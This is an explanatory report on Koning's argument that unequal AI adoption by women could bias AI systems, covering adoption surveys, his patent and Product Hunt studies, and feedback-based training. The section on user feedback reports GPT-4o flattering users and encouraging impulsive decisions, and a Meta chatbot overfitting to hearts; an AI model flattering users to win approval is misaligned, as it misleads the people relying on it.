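# Rembrand Koning's argument that unequal AI adoption could bias AI systems and widen inequality

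## What does Koning argue, and which earlier studies does it build on?

Rembrand Koning is an economist of innovation and an associate professor at Harvard Business School. Harvard's Center for International Development lists him among its affiliates working on gender and inclusion. Much of his research is about bias in innovation, both in whose ideas reach the market and in whose needs the resulting products meet. More recently, he has also studied generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request. In one field experiment described by the HBS AI Institute, he and his colleagues followed more than 300 entrepreneurs in Kenya as they started using AI in their daily work.

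In October 2024 Koning and three co-authors, Nicholas Otis, Solène Delecourt and Katelyn Cranney, released a working paper that combined surveys and web-traffic data from around the world. They concluded that women use generative AI less than men in nearly every region, sector and occupation, and warned that this could make the systems worse for women. The warning is a prediction that relies on research Koning did before ChatGPT existed.

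The adoption gap is the difference between the shares of men and women who use generative AI. Intensity of use is how often, or for how long, people who already use AI do so. Writers often quote a relative gap, which is the adoption gap divided by one group's rate, so the number depends on which group they choose. *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) summarizes a 2026 follow-up by Cranney, Delecourt and Koning, in which 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used the technology. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is 22% of the women's rate but 18% of the men's. User feedback consists of ratings, choices between answers, and conversations that a developer can use to change a model. Preference training adjusts a model towards the answers that people rate more highly.

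### The argument

Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, put the warning into one conditional sentence of their abstract. If the disparity persists, they wrote, "it risks creating a self-reinforcing cycle". Women's low use would lead to "systems trained on data that inadequately sample women's preferences and needs", and this would end by widening "existing gender disparities in technology adoption and economic opportunity". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

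1. Women use generative AI less than men do.
2. Developers learn from the people who use their systems, so they learn more from men.
3. The systems come to fit women's preferences and tasks less well.
4. Women get less out of the systems and use them less still, which starts the cycle again.
5. Meanwhile the productivity gains go mostly to the people who use the systems most, and those are men.

Koning's claims about productivity and bias are independent, so evidence against one doesn't refute the other. Even if AI companies learned nothing from their users, men would still get more of the gains as long as more men than women used the tools and the tools raised their output. The systems could also drift toward men's preferences without anyone becoming more productive.

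Koning and his co-authors are much surer that unequal adoption will widen inequality than that it will bias AI systems. Jackson (2025), in *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*, quotes them as writing that, unless researchers find and address the causes of the gap, generative AI's potential "will almost surely disproportionately benefit male users". Society might also lose "the work, inventions, and ideas women would have produced" with it. In a passage that Roberto (2025) reproduces in *Gender Divide on AI Adoption*, they reason that because the technology is still in its formative stages, having too few women among its users "may result in early biases in the user data these tools learn from". Those biases "could" then produce systems that reinforce stereotypes, and tools that do worse at the tasks women more often perform. The measured gap in use does not depend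 on this prediction, which Otis and colleagues left out of another version of the abstract. That version covers 16 studies, compared with 18 in the fuller one, and ends by calling for interventions that go beyond access.

Koning made the point himself in August 2025, when the Wall Street Journal covered the paper. His remarks are available in The Asia Business Daily's *Men Lead in Global AI Usage*, an AI-assisted translation that gives the sense of what he said but not his exact words. He said the technology will take in everyone's input and develop without gender bias only if both women and men use it. With a mostly male user base, he said, it "may reinforce gender bias or stereotypes". If the translation is faithful, this goes a little further than the abstract, which warned only of a risk, because it makes equal use a requirement for neutrality.

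Deseret News' *AI illuminating gender gaps* (2025) expresses irritation at the Journal's article, taking its lesson to be that women must now take on the extra task of using AI in order to make it neutral. In the text that Roberto reproduces, Koning and his co-authors attribute the gap to "social, cultural, and institutional frictions" rather than blaming women.

Koning and his coauthors offer evidence about men and women. The same logic would seem to apply to any group that uses AI less, such as older people, but this is an analogy, and they do not test it with their data. They also reason by analogy when they liken the biases they fear to ones that have already led to racial disparities in "generative AI performance". They cite a 2020 paper by Allison Koenecke and colleagues for this, but that paper is about automated speech recognition.

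### Who invents: the patent study

Koning's interest in products that overlook women came from personal experience. After his wife developed postpartum preeclampsia, a condition marked by high blood pressure after childbirth, the couple could not find treatments designed for new mothers, he told AFP in 2021. He then studied whether inventors' gender affects what they invent, working with Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School and John-Paul Ferguson of McGill University. *Who do we invent for?* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2021), published in the journal Science, analyzed all US biomedical patents filed from 1976 through 2010.

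That came to 441,504 patents. They inferred the inventors' likely gender from their names. To classify the inventions, as Koning explained in an article for The Conversation, they ran each patent's title, abstract and the start of its summary through the Medical Text Indexer, a US National Library of Medicine program that uses machine learning to assign subject headings. They used two of these headings, "Female" and "Male", to find the female-focused patents, meaning those whose text indicates that the invention mainly serves women's needs.

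Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2019) describe their method in more detail in *Female Inventors and Inventions*, an earlier draft of the study. Under the indexer's rules, the "Female" heading refers to organs, diseases and bodily processes, not to women as a social group. They tested the two headings separately because women might do more sex-specific research in general, for men as well as women. They assigned a gender to an inventor only if the name belonged to one gender at least 95% of the time.

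In the published results, patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than patents from all-male teams to focus on women's health. For majority-female teams the difference was 18%, according to the publisher's release, AAAS's *While women inventors focus more on women's health*. The majority-female group includes evenly split teams, according to a summary by the patent-law firm Pearce IP, *Sisters are doin' it for themselves* (2021), which gives the threshold as 50% women. Both percentages are relative increases. In the 2019 draft, about one patent in eight carried the "Female" heading, and a 35% increase would raise that to roughly one in six.

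Mostly female teams were rare, though their share of patents rose from 6.3% in 1976 to 16.2% in 2010. *Shedding light on the inventor gender gap* (Kwon, 2021) counts 56,286 patents from mostly female teams and 373,774 from mostly male ones over the whole period.

Koning and his co-authors used the difference in focus and the shortage of women inventors to estimate how many inventions were never made. They calculated that if men and women had patented equally, there would have been around 6,500 more female-focused inventions, an increase Koning puts at 12%. Kwon's article gives 3,500, but Pearce IP quotes the higher number from the paper itself, and that number also fits the 12%. Any such estimate assumes that the additional women would have chosen their topics much as the existing women inventors did.

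The pattern was similar in a companion analysis of more than two million biomedical research articles, where all-female teams were about 12% more likely to work on women's health, according to Pearce IP. Koning wrote in The Conversation that in 2010, majority-female teams produced nearly 33% of published discoveries but only 16.2% of patents. This suggests that some female-focused ideas were published but not developed further. One possible reason he listed is bias in the early feedback that women receive when they try to commercialize such ideas.

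None of this proves that having a woman on the team causes a female-focused invention, because inventors weren't assigned to teams at random. Women may go into fields like gynecology, where most inventions concern women anyway, or firms may hire more women when demand for women's health products rises. In the 2019 draft, Koning and his coauthors partly ruled out these explanations. When they compared patents within increasingly narrow disease categories, down to a level that separates atrial fibrillation from atrial flutter (both disorders of heart rhythm), at most a third of the effect disappeared. The effect was larger where a woman led the team and presumably had more say over its topic. It also remained when they used surgical patents, a field where the share of women leading teams had barely changed, as a stand-in for shifts in demand. They still wrote that their tables could not demonstrate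 causality, because they lacked an outside shock to the supply of women inventors. In the Science abstract they made a stronger claim, writing that their findings "suggest" that the inventor gap is "partially responsible" for thousands of missing inventions.

Koning told AFP of two further limits, that some men invent for women and that the data treat gender as binary. The patent analysis compared only men and women, but in The Conversation he extended its conclusion to race. He gave the example of Patricia Bath, who invented a laser treatment for cataracts after noticing that Black Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to be blind.

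The study supplies one premise for the argument about AI, that women's needs get less attention when few women make things. In IESE Business School's *Patently underrepresented* (2021), Samila described this as labor-market inequality leading to product-market inequality. But a woman who opens ChatGPT is a user, and the patent data don't include users. Medicine may also be unusually likely to show the effect. In a second 2019 draft, Koning and colleagues cautioned that not all inventions are, or can be, gendered, and that physical differences matter more when an invention targets the human body. It is unclear how far findings from medicine apply to an assistant that drafts emails and writes code.

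The patent study fits more closely with the warning about lost inventions. If generative AI helps people invent and women use it less, there should be fewer inventions by women, and the 2021 findings suggest there should also be fewer inventions for women. This link, like the one about makers, is an inference from the resemblance between the two papers. The 2024 paper's passage on biased user data does not cite the patent study.

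### Who reacts first: the Product Hunt study

The AI working paper does cite another of Koning's papers, *Sampling Bias in Entrepreneurial Experiments*, which is about users. Koning wrote it with Ruiqing Cao of the Stockholm School of Economics and Ramana Nanda of Imperial College London. *Management Science* published it in October 2024, the same month the AI working paper appeared (Cao, Koning and Nanda, 2024). The method is easiest to follow in the study's own working-paper version, revised in March 2023 (Cao, Koning and Nanda, 2021). They use "sampling bias" to mean a mismatch between the people who test a product and the people it should serve.

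The study uses data from Product Hunt, a website where startups launch new digital products. The site features about 20 products a day on its home page, and users, mostly people from the technology industry, vote for the ones they like. Founders treat a launch as an experiment, and they and their investors use the response to judge whether the idea has a future. The authors estimate that 90% of the site's visitors were men, so founders with products for women were testing them mostly on men. The sample consists of 5,742 first launches between October 2016 and October 2018, all by startups that had raised at most one round of funding.

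To decide which products were female-focused, the authors looked at the words their makers used on launch day. They relied on a word embedding, a model that turns each word into a point in a space of 300 dimensions so that words with related meanings lie close together. Theirs had learned from the text of Wikipedia. Imagine a line in that space from the point for "he" to the point for "she". Any other word, such as "pregnancy", has a position along that line, and the authors computed it as

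F(w) = ⟨f − m, w − m⟩ / |f − m|² − ½

where w is the word in question, f the female word and m the male one. A word halfway between them scores 0. "She" itself scores +½ and "he" −½. The authors did the same with "woman" and "man" and with "female" and "male", gave more weight to words that are rare on the site, and boiled the results down to one score per product. The top quarter of products counted as female-focused, the bottom quarter as male-focused, and the middle half as gender-neutral.

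Babee on Board, an app for pregnant passengers who want a seat on public transport, scored among the most female-focused products. Beard Bib 2.0, a catcher for hair clippings, scored near the other end of the scale. A score like this will reflect some stereotypes. A personal shopper for busy parents landed at the 90th percentile, which the authors defend by arguing that women do more of the parenting. But the score also tracks real preferences, since women were more likely than men to vote for high-scoring products, even after the authors allowed for how readily each person voted and how good each product was.

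They then tracked visits to each startup's website from six months before launch to twelve months after. Traffic to female-focused and gender-neutral products grew similarly before launch. After launch, the female-focused products had about 45% less traffic than the neutral ones and were five percentage points less likely to have any visitors. Male-focused products kept up with the neutral ones, so the smaller market for a single-gender product does not by itself explain the gap. The gap was just as wide among products from all-male teams, so the founders' gender does not explain it either.

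The finding so far is a correlation, but Product Hunt's daily email newsletter makes a stronger test possible than in the patent study. The newsletter mostly covers products from earlier launches, and its contents depend on things like sponsorship and company news. One issue was a paid advertisement for Nurx, a birth-control startup. When an issue features something strongly female-focused, more women visit the site that day. The startups in the sample had all posted by 7 a.m. Pacific time, before the newsletter goes out, so they could not time their launches to suit it. The number of women in their audience was therefore close to random.

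The lottery had a large effect on the growth of female-focused products. The authors scored each newsletter from 0 to 1 by its most female-focused product. At 0, the estimated effect of being female-focused on a product's growth was −0.88 on a logarithmic scale. Going from 0 to 1 added 1.28, more than erasing that penalty. The standard errors were 0.20 and 0.37, so neither estimate looks like noise. The evidence also counted against other explanations. On days with more female-focused newsletters, men did not vote for female-focused products any more often, male-focused products gained nothing, and the startups that launched were much like those that launched on other days. This is still not a randomized trial, but it is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the patents can provide.

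One day's audience can matter a year later partly because early users tell their friends. The authors also think that founders and investors learn the wrong lesson from that audience. Even founders who know it is mostly male can't solve the problem by disregarding the men, because a test on 100 people, 90 of them men, leaves only ten women, too few to convince anybody. Consistent with this, founders of female-focused products put less into developing them in the following years, and investors were less likely to fund them. Both differences were smaller when the newsletter had brought in more women.

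Koning himself links the Product Hunt study to AI. His sentence about early biases in user data, in the passage that Roberto reproduces, cites the study in support of "self-reinforcing gender disparities". In the 2023 revision, he and his co-authors had already likened launch platforms to AI tools that amplify the biases in their training data.

The Product Hunt study is a closer parallel to the AI argument than the patent research, but it has gaps. Products for women did poorly on the site, but Cao and colleagues could not observe whether founders also reshaped their products to please men, and they list this among the study's limits. The AI argument depends on such reshaping, because ChatGPT will not shut down for lack of women users; the worry is that it will come to suit them less. Cao and colleagues also did not test whether women later stayed away from the site, which would make the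 process a cycle. They leave open the question of why so few platforms have a majority of women.

ChatGPT also differs in scale. The problem of the ten testers arises only where there are few women, and women made up 42% of ChatGPT's roughly 200 million average monthly users between November 2022 and May 2024, according to the Journal article excerpted in Price's (2025) *The Large Gender Gap in Who Uses AI*. A developer with about 84 million female users does not lack data on women. If its models drift toward men anyway, the likelier reason is that it relies on the uncorrected total, in which men's reactions outweigh women's. Cao and colleagues also modeled that mistake, as a "naive" founder who never corrects for a male audience, but they had in mind an audience of nine men to one woman, while ChatGPT's was closer to six to four.

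## How much less do women use generative AI, and why?

The six-to-four split among ChatGPT's users covers the period up to May 2024. Since then the split has become nearly even, and in the United States almost as many women as men now use a chatbot at least sometimes. Men still use the tools more often and for longer, so the size of the gap depends a lot on what a study measures.

### The 2024 synthesis and the Kenyan offers

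In the 16-study version of their paper, which covers about 100,000 people in 26 countries, Otis and colleagues found women 24.6% less likely than men to use generative AI. Press reports often quote figures from the paper without saying which version they come from. According to the essay *Are women missing out on AI*, the team searched Google Scholar and included every study that recorded both AI use and gender. The only study in which women used AI more than men was a survey of tech workers by the consulting firm BCG. Women's use was 3% higher in that survey, mostly because of senior women in technical roles.

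The 18-study version covers 143,008 people, according to the count Roberto quotes, and has a slightly smaller gap. Jackson reports that women were about 20% less likely to use the technology, and that across 12 of the studies they had 22% lower odds of using it. Odds are the share of people who use AI divided by the share who don't, so a gap looks bigger if odds are mistaken for likelihoods. AI for Education's *The Gender Gap & GenAI* makes this mistake when it describes women as "22% less likely" to use the tools. If half of men used a tool, 22% lower odds would mean that about 44% of women used it, which is only 12% less likely. The gap also varied between groups. The Asia Business Daily puts it at 21 percentage points among doctoral students and as much as 31 among university students and entrepreneurs.

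Surveys rely on self-reports, so the team also used traffic estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. Women made up 42.4% of users at Perplexity, an AI search tool, and 31.2% at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The gap looked wider on phone apps, with women accounting for 27.2% of ChatGPT downloads between May 2023 and November 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal extract in DrWeb's Domain's *WSJ* (2025). All of these shares are rough. *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, 2024) cites a World Bank study, also based on internet traffic, that put women at 33% of ChatGPT's users, nine points below Similarweb's estimate.

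Women might use AI less because fewer of them have access to it. Otis and colleagues tested this in Kenya by offering people access. When they gave 640 small-business owners access to an AI mentor on WhatsApp, women were 14% less likely than men to ask it for advice. They also offered 17,541 Facebook users the chance to try ChatGPT, and women were 12% less likely to use it. Both figures come from the 16-study version. Jackson reports that the ChatGPT figure is 13.1% in the 18-study version.

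So some women don't use the tool even when a researcher offers it to them. We can learn less from the offers about how much access matters. Both gaps are smaller than the 24.6% in the surveys, but that may be because Kenyan entrepreneurs and Facebook users differ from the people surveyed elsewhere. An offer of ChatGPT also doesn't give everyone the same phone, data allowance or free time. Otis and colleagues wrote in one copy of their abstract that the gap remained when access was "equalized", but "improved", the word they used in another copy, is safer.

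### The 2026 update

Cranney, Delecourt and Koning repeated the exercise in 2026 with 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Ethier reports that the rates of 47.8% for men and 39.3% for women come from roughly 319,000 people in the studies that covered both. Men's rate was 22% higher than women's, but women's odds were 29% lower than men's, because men's odds were 0.478/0.522, or about 0.92, and women's were 0.393/0.607, or about 0.65. The 2024 paper found 22% lower odds for women, but this doesn't show that the gap has grown since, because the two odds figures come from different sets of studies.

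Ethier writes that the gap has narrowed over time but has stalled at around 16% since early 2025. The 22% is an average that includes the early years. The article doesn't specify whether the 16% is a percentage of men's rate or women's. If it is a percentage of women's rate, as the 22% is, then where half of men use AI, about 43% of women do.

According to the update, women also spend less time than men on the ten most-visited AI tools, and the difference is growing for the most advanced products.

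### Signs that the gap is closing

OpenAI's data suggest a faster change. *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company's summary of a study with the Harvard economist David Deming, reports that the share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. In the first few weeks after ChatGPT's release, as many as 80% of users were male, according to Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025).

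Guessing gender from names is a crude method. The percentages leave out names OpenAI could not classify, and the study covers only consumer plans, so it misses people who use ChatGPT through an employer's account. Even so, these limitations are unlikely to explain all of a 15-point rise. OpenAI's starting figure was lower than Similarweb's 42%, so the company did not begin with a flattering estimate. Fast growth in poorer countries may have changed the mix of names and caused some of the rise.

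A large survey of Americans gives a similar picture. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 50% of men and 47% of women said they ever use AI chatbots, compared with 39% and 28% in 2024. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. The 2024 survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and only those who had heard of chatbots got the question. That makes the comparison less certain, but the new wording would have to affect women and men very differently to turn an 11-point gap into a 3-point one. Park's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026) presented the same results again in October, so headlines from that month are not newer evidence.

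In the same survey, however, 27% of men and 20% of women used chatbots every day. Among chatbot users, 54% of men and 43% of women did so daily. Men and women were equally likely to use ChatGPT (44% each), but more men used Google's Gemini (29% of men to 20% of women), Microsoft's Copilot (22% to 13%) and Claude (9% to 4%). OpenAI could therefore be right that women have caught up on ChatGPT, even though a gap remains across AI tools as a whole.

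*Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, combines a survey of more than 5,000 American adults with records of desktop browsing. In the survey, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI. The browsing records showed no statistically significant difference in whether men and women had ever used it, but men who used AI spent 4.6% of their browsing time on it, compared with 2.9% for women who used it. The survey and browsing results may differ because women underreport their use or men exaggerate theirs. The browsing sample may also have been too small to detect a modest gap, and desktop records leave out phone use.

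Lean In's *Women use AI less often at work and get less credit*, a survey of 1,015 Americans in March 2026, found the same pattern at work. Men were slightly more likely to have ever used AI on the job and somewhat more likely to use it daily or constantly. With only about 500 people of each gender, chance alone could produce differences of five or six points, but these differences are in the same direction as Pew's.

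| What the study counted | Men | Women | Men's figure exceeds women's by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use, 2026 synthesis (Ethier) | 47.8% | 39.3% | 22% |
| Ever use chatbots (Pew Research Center) | 50% | 47% | 6% |
| Use chatbots daily (Pew Research Center) | 27% | 20% | 35% |
| Ever used AI at work (Lean In) | 78% | 73% | 7% |
| Use AI at work daily or constantly (Lean In) | 33% | 27% | 22% |
| Share of browsing time spent on AI tools, among users (Shorenstein Center) | 4.6% | 2.9% | 59% |

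American women are nearly as likely as men to use AI, but the gap in how much they use it is larger. That larger gap may matter more for Koning's argument, because a developer that learns from conversations gets many more of them from a daily user than from someone who logs in once a month. The data could therefore stay skewed even after women are as likely as men to use AI.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from when the data were collected. Newspapers were still quoting the 42% figure for ChatGPT in August 2025, more than a year after the data behind it ended. Europe may be going through the same change later. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports a gap of 4.1 percentage points in the use of generative AI at work across 35 European countries in 2024. It cites later work by Alexander Bick and colleagues, who found much smaller gender differences by late 2025, and raises the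 possibility that European women were late adopters rather than permanently behind. In Ukraine, 69% of women use AI compared with 59% of men, according to 24 Канал's *Чоловіки чи жінки* (2026).

None of this fully reconciles the plateau of 16% with Pew's three-point gap. Cranney and colleagues pooled many countries and many kinds of sample, and the United States may be further along than most countries.

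Gender is only one of the divides in AI use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* large gaps in adoption between the United States and Europe, and between European countries, which partly reflect differences in their workers and firms. Imas notes in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, using Anthropic's data, that Claude use is heavily concentrated in rich countries such as Israel and Singapore. But ChatGPT is spreading fastest in the poorest countries, where OpenAI measured growth rates more than four times those of the richest by May 2025. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italy, found much larger gender gaps among older people.

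### Why women use it less

Men and women tend to do different jobs, and some jobs offer more uses for AI, which explains at most part of the gap. A survey of 100,000 workers in Denmark found women less likely to use ChatGPT than men in the same occupation. In Germany, a gap of 8% remained after researchers allowed for age, education, income, professional context, skills and attitudes, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. In the 35-country European study, the gap was widest among workers whose jobs are most exposed to generative AI, the opposite of what one would expect if women used it less only because their jobs had little use for it.

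Cranney, Delecourt and Koning attribute the gap to differences in familiarity and argue that it shrinks as people get to know the tools. Pew found that 48% of men but only 38% of women had heard a lot about chatbots, which fits this explanation. But people get to know a tool by using it, so low familiarity may be as much a result of low use as a cause.

Confidence has the same problem, but some evidence separates it from other beliefs. Anders Humlum, an economist who worked on the Danish survey, says in SHRM's *How to Address the AI Adoption Gender Gap* that women were no more skeptical than men about how much time ChatGPT could save, but were less confident about using it. Carvajal and colleagues tested the skill of business students in Norway and found that men were 34% more successful at writing prompts on average. But women with the best admission grades did at least as well as comparable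 men, succeeding 46% of the time against 39%. These women still used AI only about half as much, so a lack of ability doesn't explain their lower use.

When the workplace publication Charter asked Delecourt what caused the gap, she said she was speculating, because the paper had not shown the causes. She suggested that AI has a masculine image, that women have less time to experiment because they do more of the housework and childcare, and that women may feel guiltier about using something that seems like cheating. She said it would take an experiment to tell these explanations apart.

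Lack of time is a plausible explanation for the gap, but the evidence is indirect. Early attempts with a chatbot often disappoint, and people with more free time can keep trying. The Italian study attributes the larger gaps it found among older people to time constraints that build up over the life course, and Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, likewise argue that care work leaves women less time to learn the tools. But older women differ from younger ones in many other ways, including the technology they grew up with. Lack of time also does little to explain the gap among the Norwegian students, most of whom were bachelor's students and presumably had few children to look after.

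There is better evidence for guilt about cheating, most of it from the same Norwegian study. Carvajal and colleagues surveyed 595 students at the NHH Norwegian School of Economics between November 2023 and April 2024. All were in the same program, so differences in subject cannot explain the results. About 76% of the men and 61% of the women used AI tools at least occasionally, and men were more than twice as likely to pay for a subscription. More men (64%) than women (50%) disagreed that using AI for course assignments was cheating.

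The researchers then ran an experiment in which some students read about a course that allowed AI and others about a course that banned it. Each student said whether they would use it. When AI was allowed, 87.3% of men and 82.8% of women intended to use it. When it was banned, 66.7% of men and 45.6% of women did, which widened the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 21.1. The ban had the strongest effect on the women with the best grades, who planned to use AI as much as men did when it was allowed but planned not to use it when it was banned.

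This is good evidence that rules can open or close a gap in what students say they will do. But the question was hypothetical, and NHH ranks near the top of Norwegian programs for AI use, so people with less exposure might respond differently. The gap under a ban also reflects men's choices as much as women's, since two thirds of the men said they would break the rule. A ban does not explain the gap in the students' actual use, because most of them took the survey in November 2023, a month before the school published clear guidelines. Some women may have treated the lack of a rule as a prohibition, but the experiment did not test an unclear policy.

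Carvajal and colleagues also report that the gender gap was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for students' preferences, perceptions and exposure to AI. This is weaker evidence about what causes the gap than it seems, because two of the best predictors of use were how much students enjoyed the tools and how much they thought their peers used them. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day will probably come to enjoy it more and know more people who do the same.

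Koning has put more weight on how other people judge women. *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that women "face greater penalties in being judged as not having expertise". He was more tentative about whether this keeps women away from AI, saying they "might be worried" that others would think they had "cheated" by using ChatGPT, even when they got the answer right. This last point is a conjecture, although Koning, unlike Delecourt, did not call his explanation speculation.

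An experiment in the same article seems to support him. Zehra Chatoo, a former Meta strategist who founded the think tank Code For Good Now, used AI to produce two identical résumés, one for Emily Clarke and one for James Clarke. She showed them to two groups from a sample of 1,000 British adults, who knew that AI had helped write the résumés. Reviewers were 22% more likely to question whether Emily could be trusted and twice as likely to doubt her competence. One said Emily couldn't even write a résumé herself, while another said James had just needed a bit of help.

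The experiment as reported has a serious gap. Every reviewer knew about the AI, so we can't tell whether Emily would have scored worse than James anyway. To show that using AI hurts women more, Chatoo would have needed a second group of reviewers who judged the same résumés without that information, and then compared how much knowing about the AI lowered each candidate's score. The experiment also measured only how reviewers judge candidates, and women would have to expect such treatment for it to change their behavior. Some apparently do, since 29% of women in Lean In's survey worried that using AI would look like cheating, compared with 22% of men. Among those who had used AI at work, 18% of women and 23% of men had received praise for it.

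Employers may contribute to the gap by encouraging men more. The Shorenstein Center found that employed women were less likely than men to report AI training, mentorship or encouragement at work, and that both men and women who had this support used AI more. But managers may encourage employees who are already keen on AI, so the support could be a result of use rather than a cause.

Women may also have a lower opinion of the technology. In Pew's survey, 33% of women expected AI to affect them negatively over the next 20 years and 17% expected a positive effect, while men were about evenly divided. Lean In found that women were more likely to question AI's accuracy and to have ethical reservations about it. Training and clearer rules would do little to increase use among women who understand the tools and have decided against them. The surveys don't measure how many of the women who avoid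 AI are in this group.

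## Would fewer women users make AI systems serve women worse?

Women could use AI less without the systems getting any worse for them. Koning's prediction holds only if users change the systems they use, and if men change them differently than women would. This is the least tested part of his argument. User feedback can change a model, and men and women judge some answers differently, but nobody seems to have shown that a mostly male user base has made any chatbot less useful to women.

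### How people shape a model

A chatbot starts as a model trained to predict text, using a huge collection of writing, much of it from the web. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then trains the model on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Next, the company has the model answer prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

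Many developers get such signals from paid raters, who compare two answers and pick the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and use its predictions as scores. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that the raters are often crowdworkers, tech workers or university students, who don't represent the world's population. But that would be true no matter how many women used ChatGPT. The user base matters even less in Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model does much of the rating, following a short list of written principles.

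Developers can also train a model on users' ratings and conversations, and use their reactions to decide which version to release. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use it. If most of those users are men, the test has the same sampling bias as a launch on Product Hunt, even if the company never trains on their conversations.

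OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. This default applies to personal accounts. OpenAI does not train on data from business, education and developer accounts by default, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. Users who have opted out still submit the entire conversation as feedback if they click thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic adopted a similar policy for Claude in September 2025, switching from opt-in to opt-out consent, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) also extended data storage to five years for people who allow training.

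These rules make the gap in AI use at work less important here, because conversations in company accounts mostly stay out of training. Consumer use matters more, and women had become a slight majority (52%) of ChatGPT's consumer users by OpenAI's name-based count. Women may still supply less of the data than men. Based on the Shorenstein Center's browsing records, women would account for only about 39% of the time spent on AI if equal numbers of men and women used it and spent the same total time browsing.

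### Two cases of user feedback changing a model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause.

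User reactions also affected the decision to launch. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and the company followed the users' judgment. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The episode supports Koning's assumption that users can change a model, and quickly, but it had nothing to do with gender. A drift toward men's preferences might be harder to notice than flattery, because an average of everyone's ratings would hide a change that men liked and women didn't. One of OpenAI's planned fixes, an early test phase for volunteers, could add to the problem if most of them are men.

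Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured the effect of such training at Meta, whose chatbot lets people mark an answer with a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to two others that relied on paid annotators, one for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and one for safety (0.3). In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving the heart score a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. The model's tone became more bubbly, while its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the researchers trained it too strongly to earn hearts, it started ending its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

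Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, and the hearts cluster in areas such as bonding with the AI and personal writing. The whole training signal therefore comes from a small group of enthusiastic users. Its effect on women depends on their share of that group, which could be higher or lower than their share of all users. If women give more hearts than men do, this kind of training would favor women's preferences even on a mostly male platform.

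### Do men and women want different answers?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, come closest to testing this directly. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotyped than women did. But men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly on helpfulness, the quality closest to Koning's worry about tools that do worse at women's tasks. The setup may also have exaggerated the differences, since the prompts were about gender and the model had no safety filtering.

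The researchers then trained one set of models on women's ratings and another on the same number of men's ratings. Across seven models, the versions trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. In a separate experiment, training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no such training, an effect about seven times as large. The 0.035 is also the difference between all-female and all-male feedback, so going from 50% women to 45% would presumably change toxicity far less.

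Women also disagreed a lot with one another. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women and the same among men.

Other studies find differences that are similarly modest or hard to interpret. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analyzed 1,500 people's own descriptions of what they wanted from AI, taken from PRISM, a 2024 dataset. Men were slightly less likely than women to ask for friendliness, politeness and creativity. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) found that men trusted the models more and had fewer concerns about bias, which could lead them to rate the same answer more generously.

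Age seems to affect how helpful people find AI answers more than gender does. In Ali and colleagues' data, people in their fifties rated answers 40.6% less helpful than younger people did. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans under 35 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. The study did not break the results down by gender. Petrova and colleagues warn that training on feedback from a narrow, tech-savvy group could create loops that exclude everyone else. This is close to Koning's self-reinforcing cycle, but they did not test it either.

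### A toy example

Even where men and women want different things, the effect of having fewer women users depends on how a developer combines users' feedback. Suppose, as an invented example, that all women want an answer at 0 on some scale and all men want one at 10. The developer gives everyone the same answer, which can be either the average of what users ask for or the one the majority wants.

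| Women's share of feedback | Answer if the developer averages | Answer if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Product Hunt's audience) | 9.0 | 10 |
| 45% | 5.5 | 10 |
| 52% | 4.8 | 0 |

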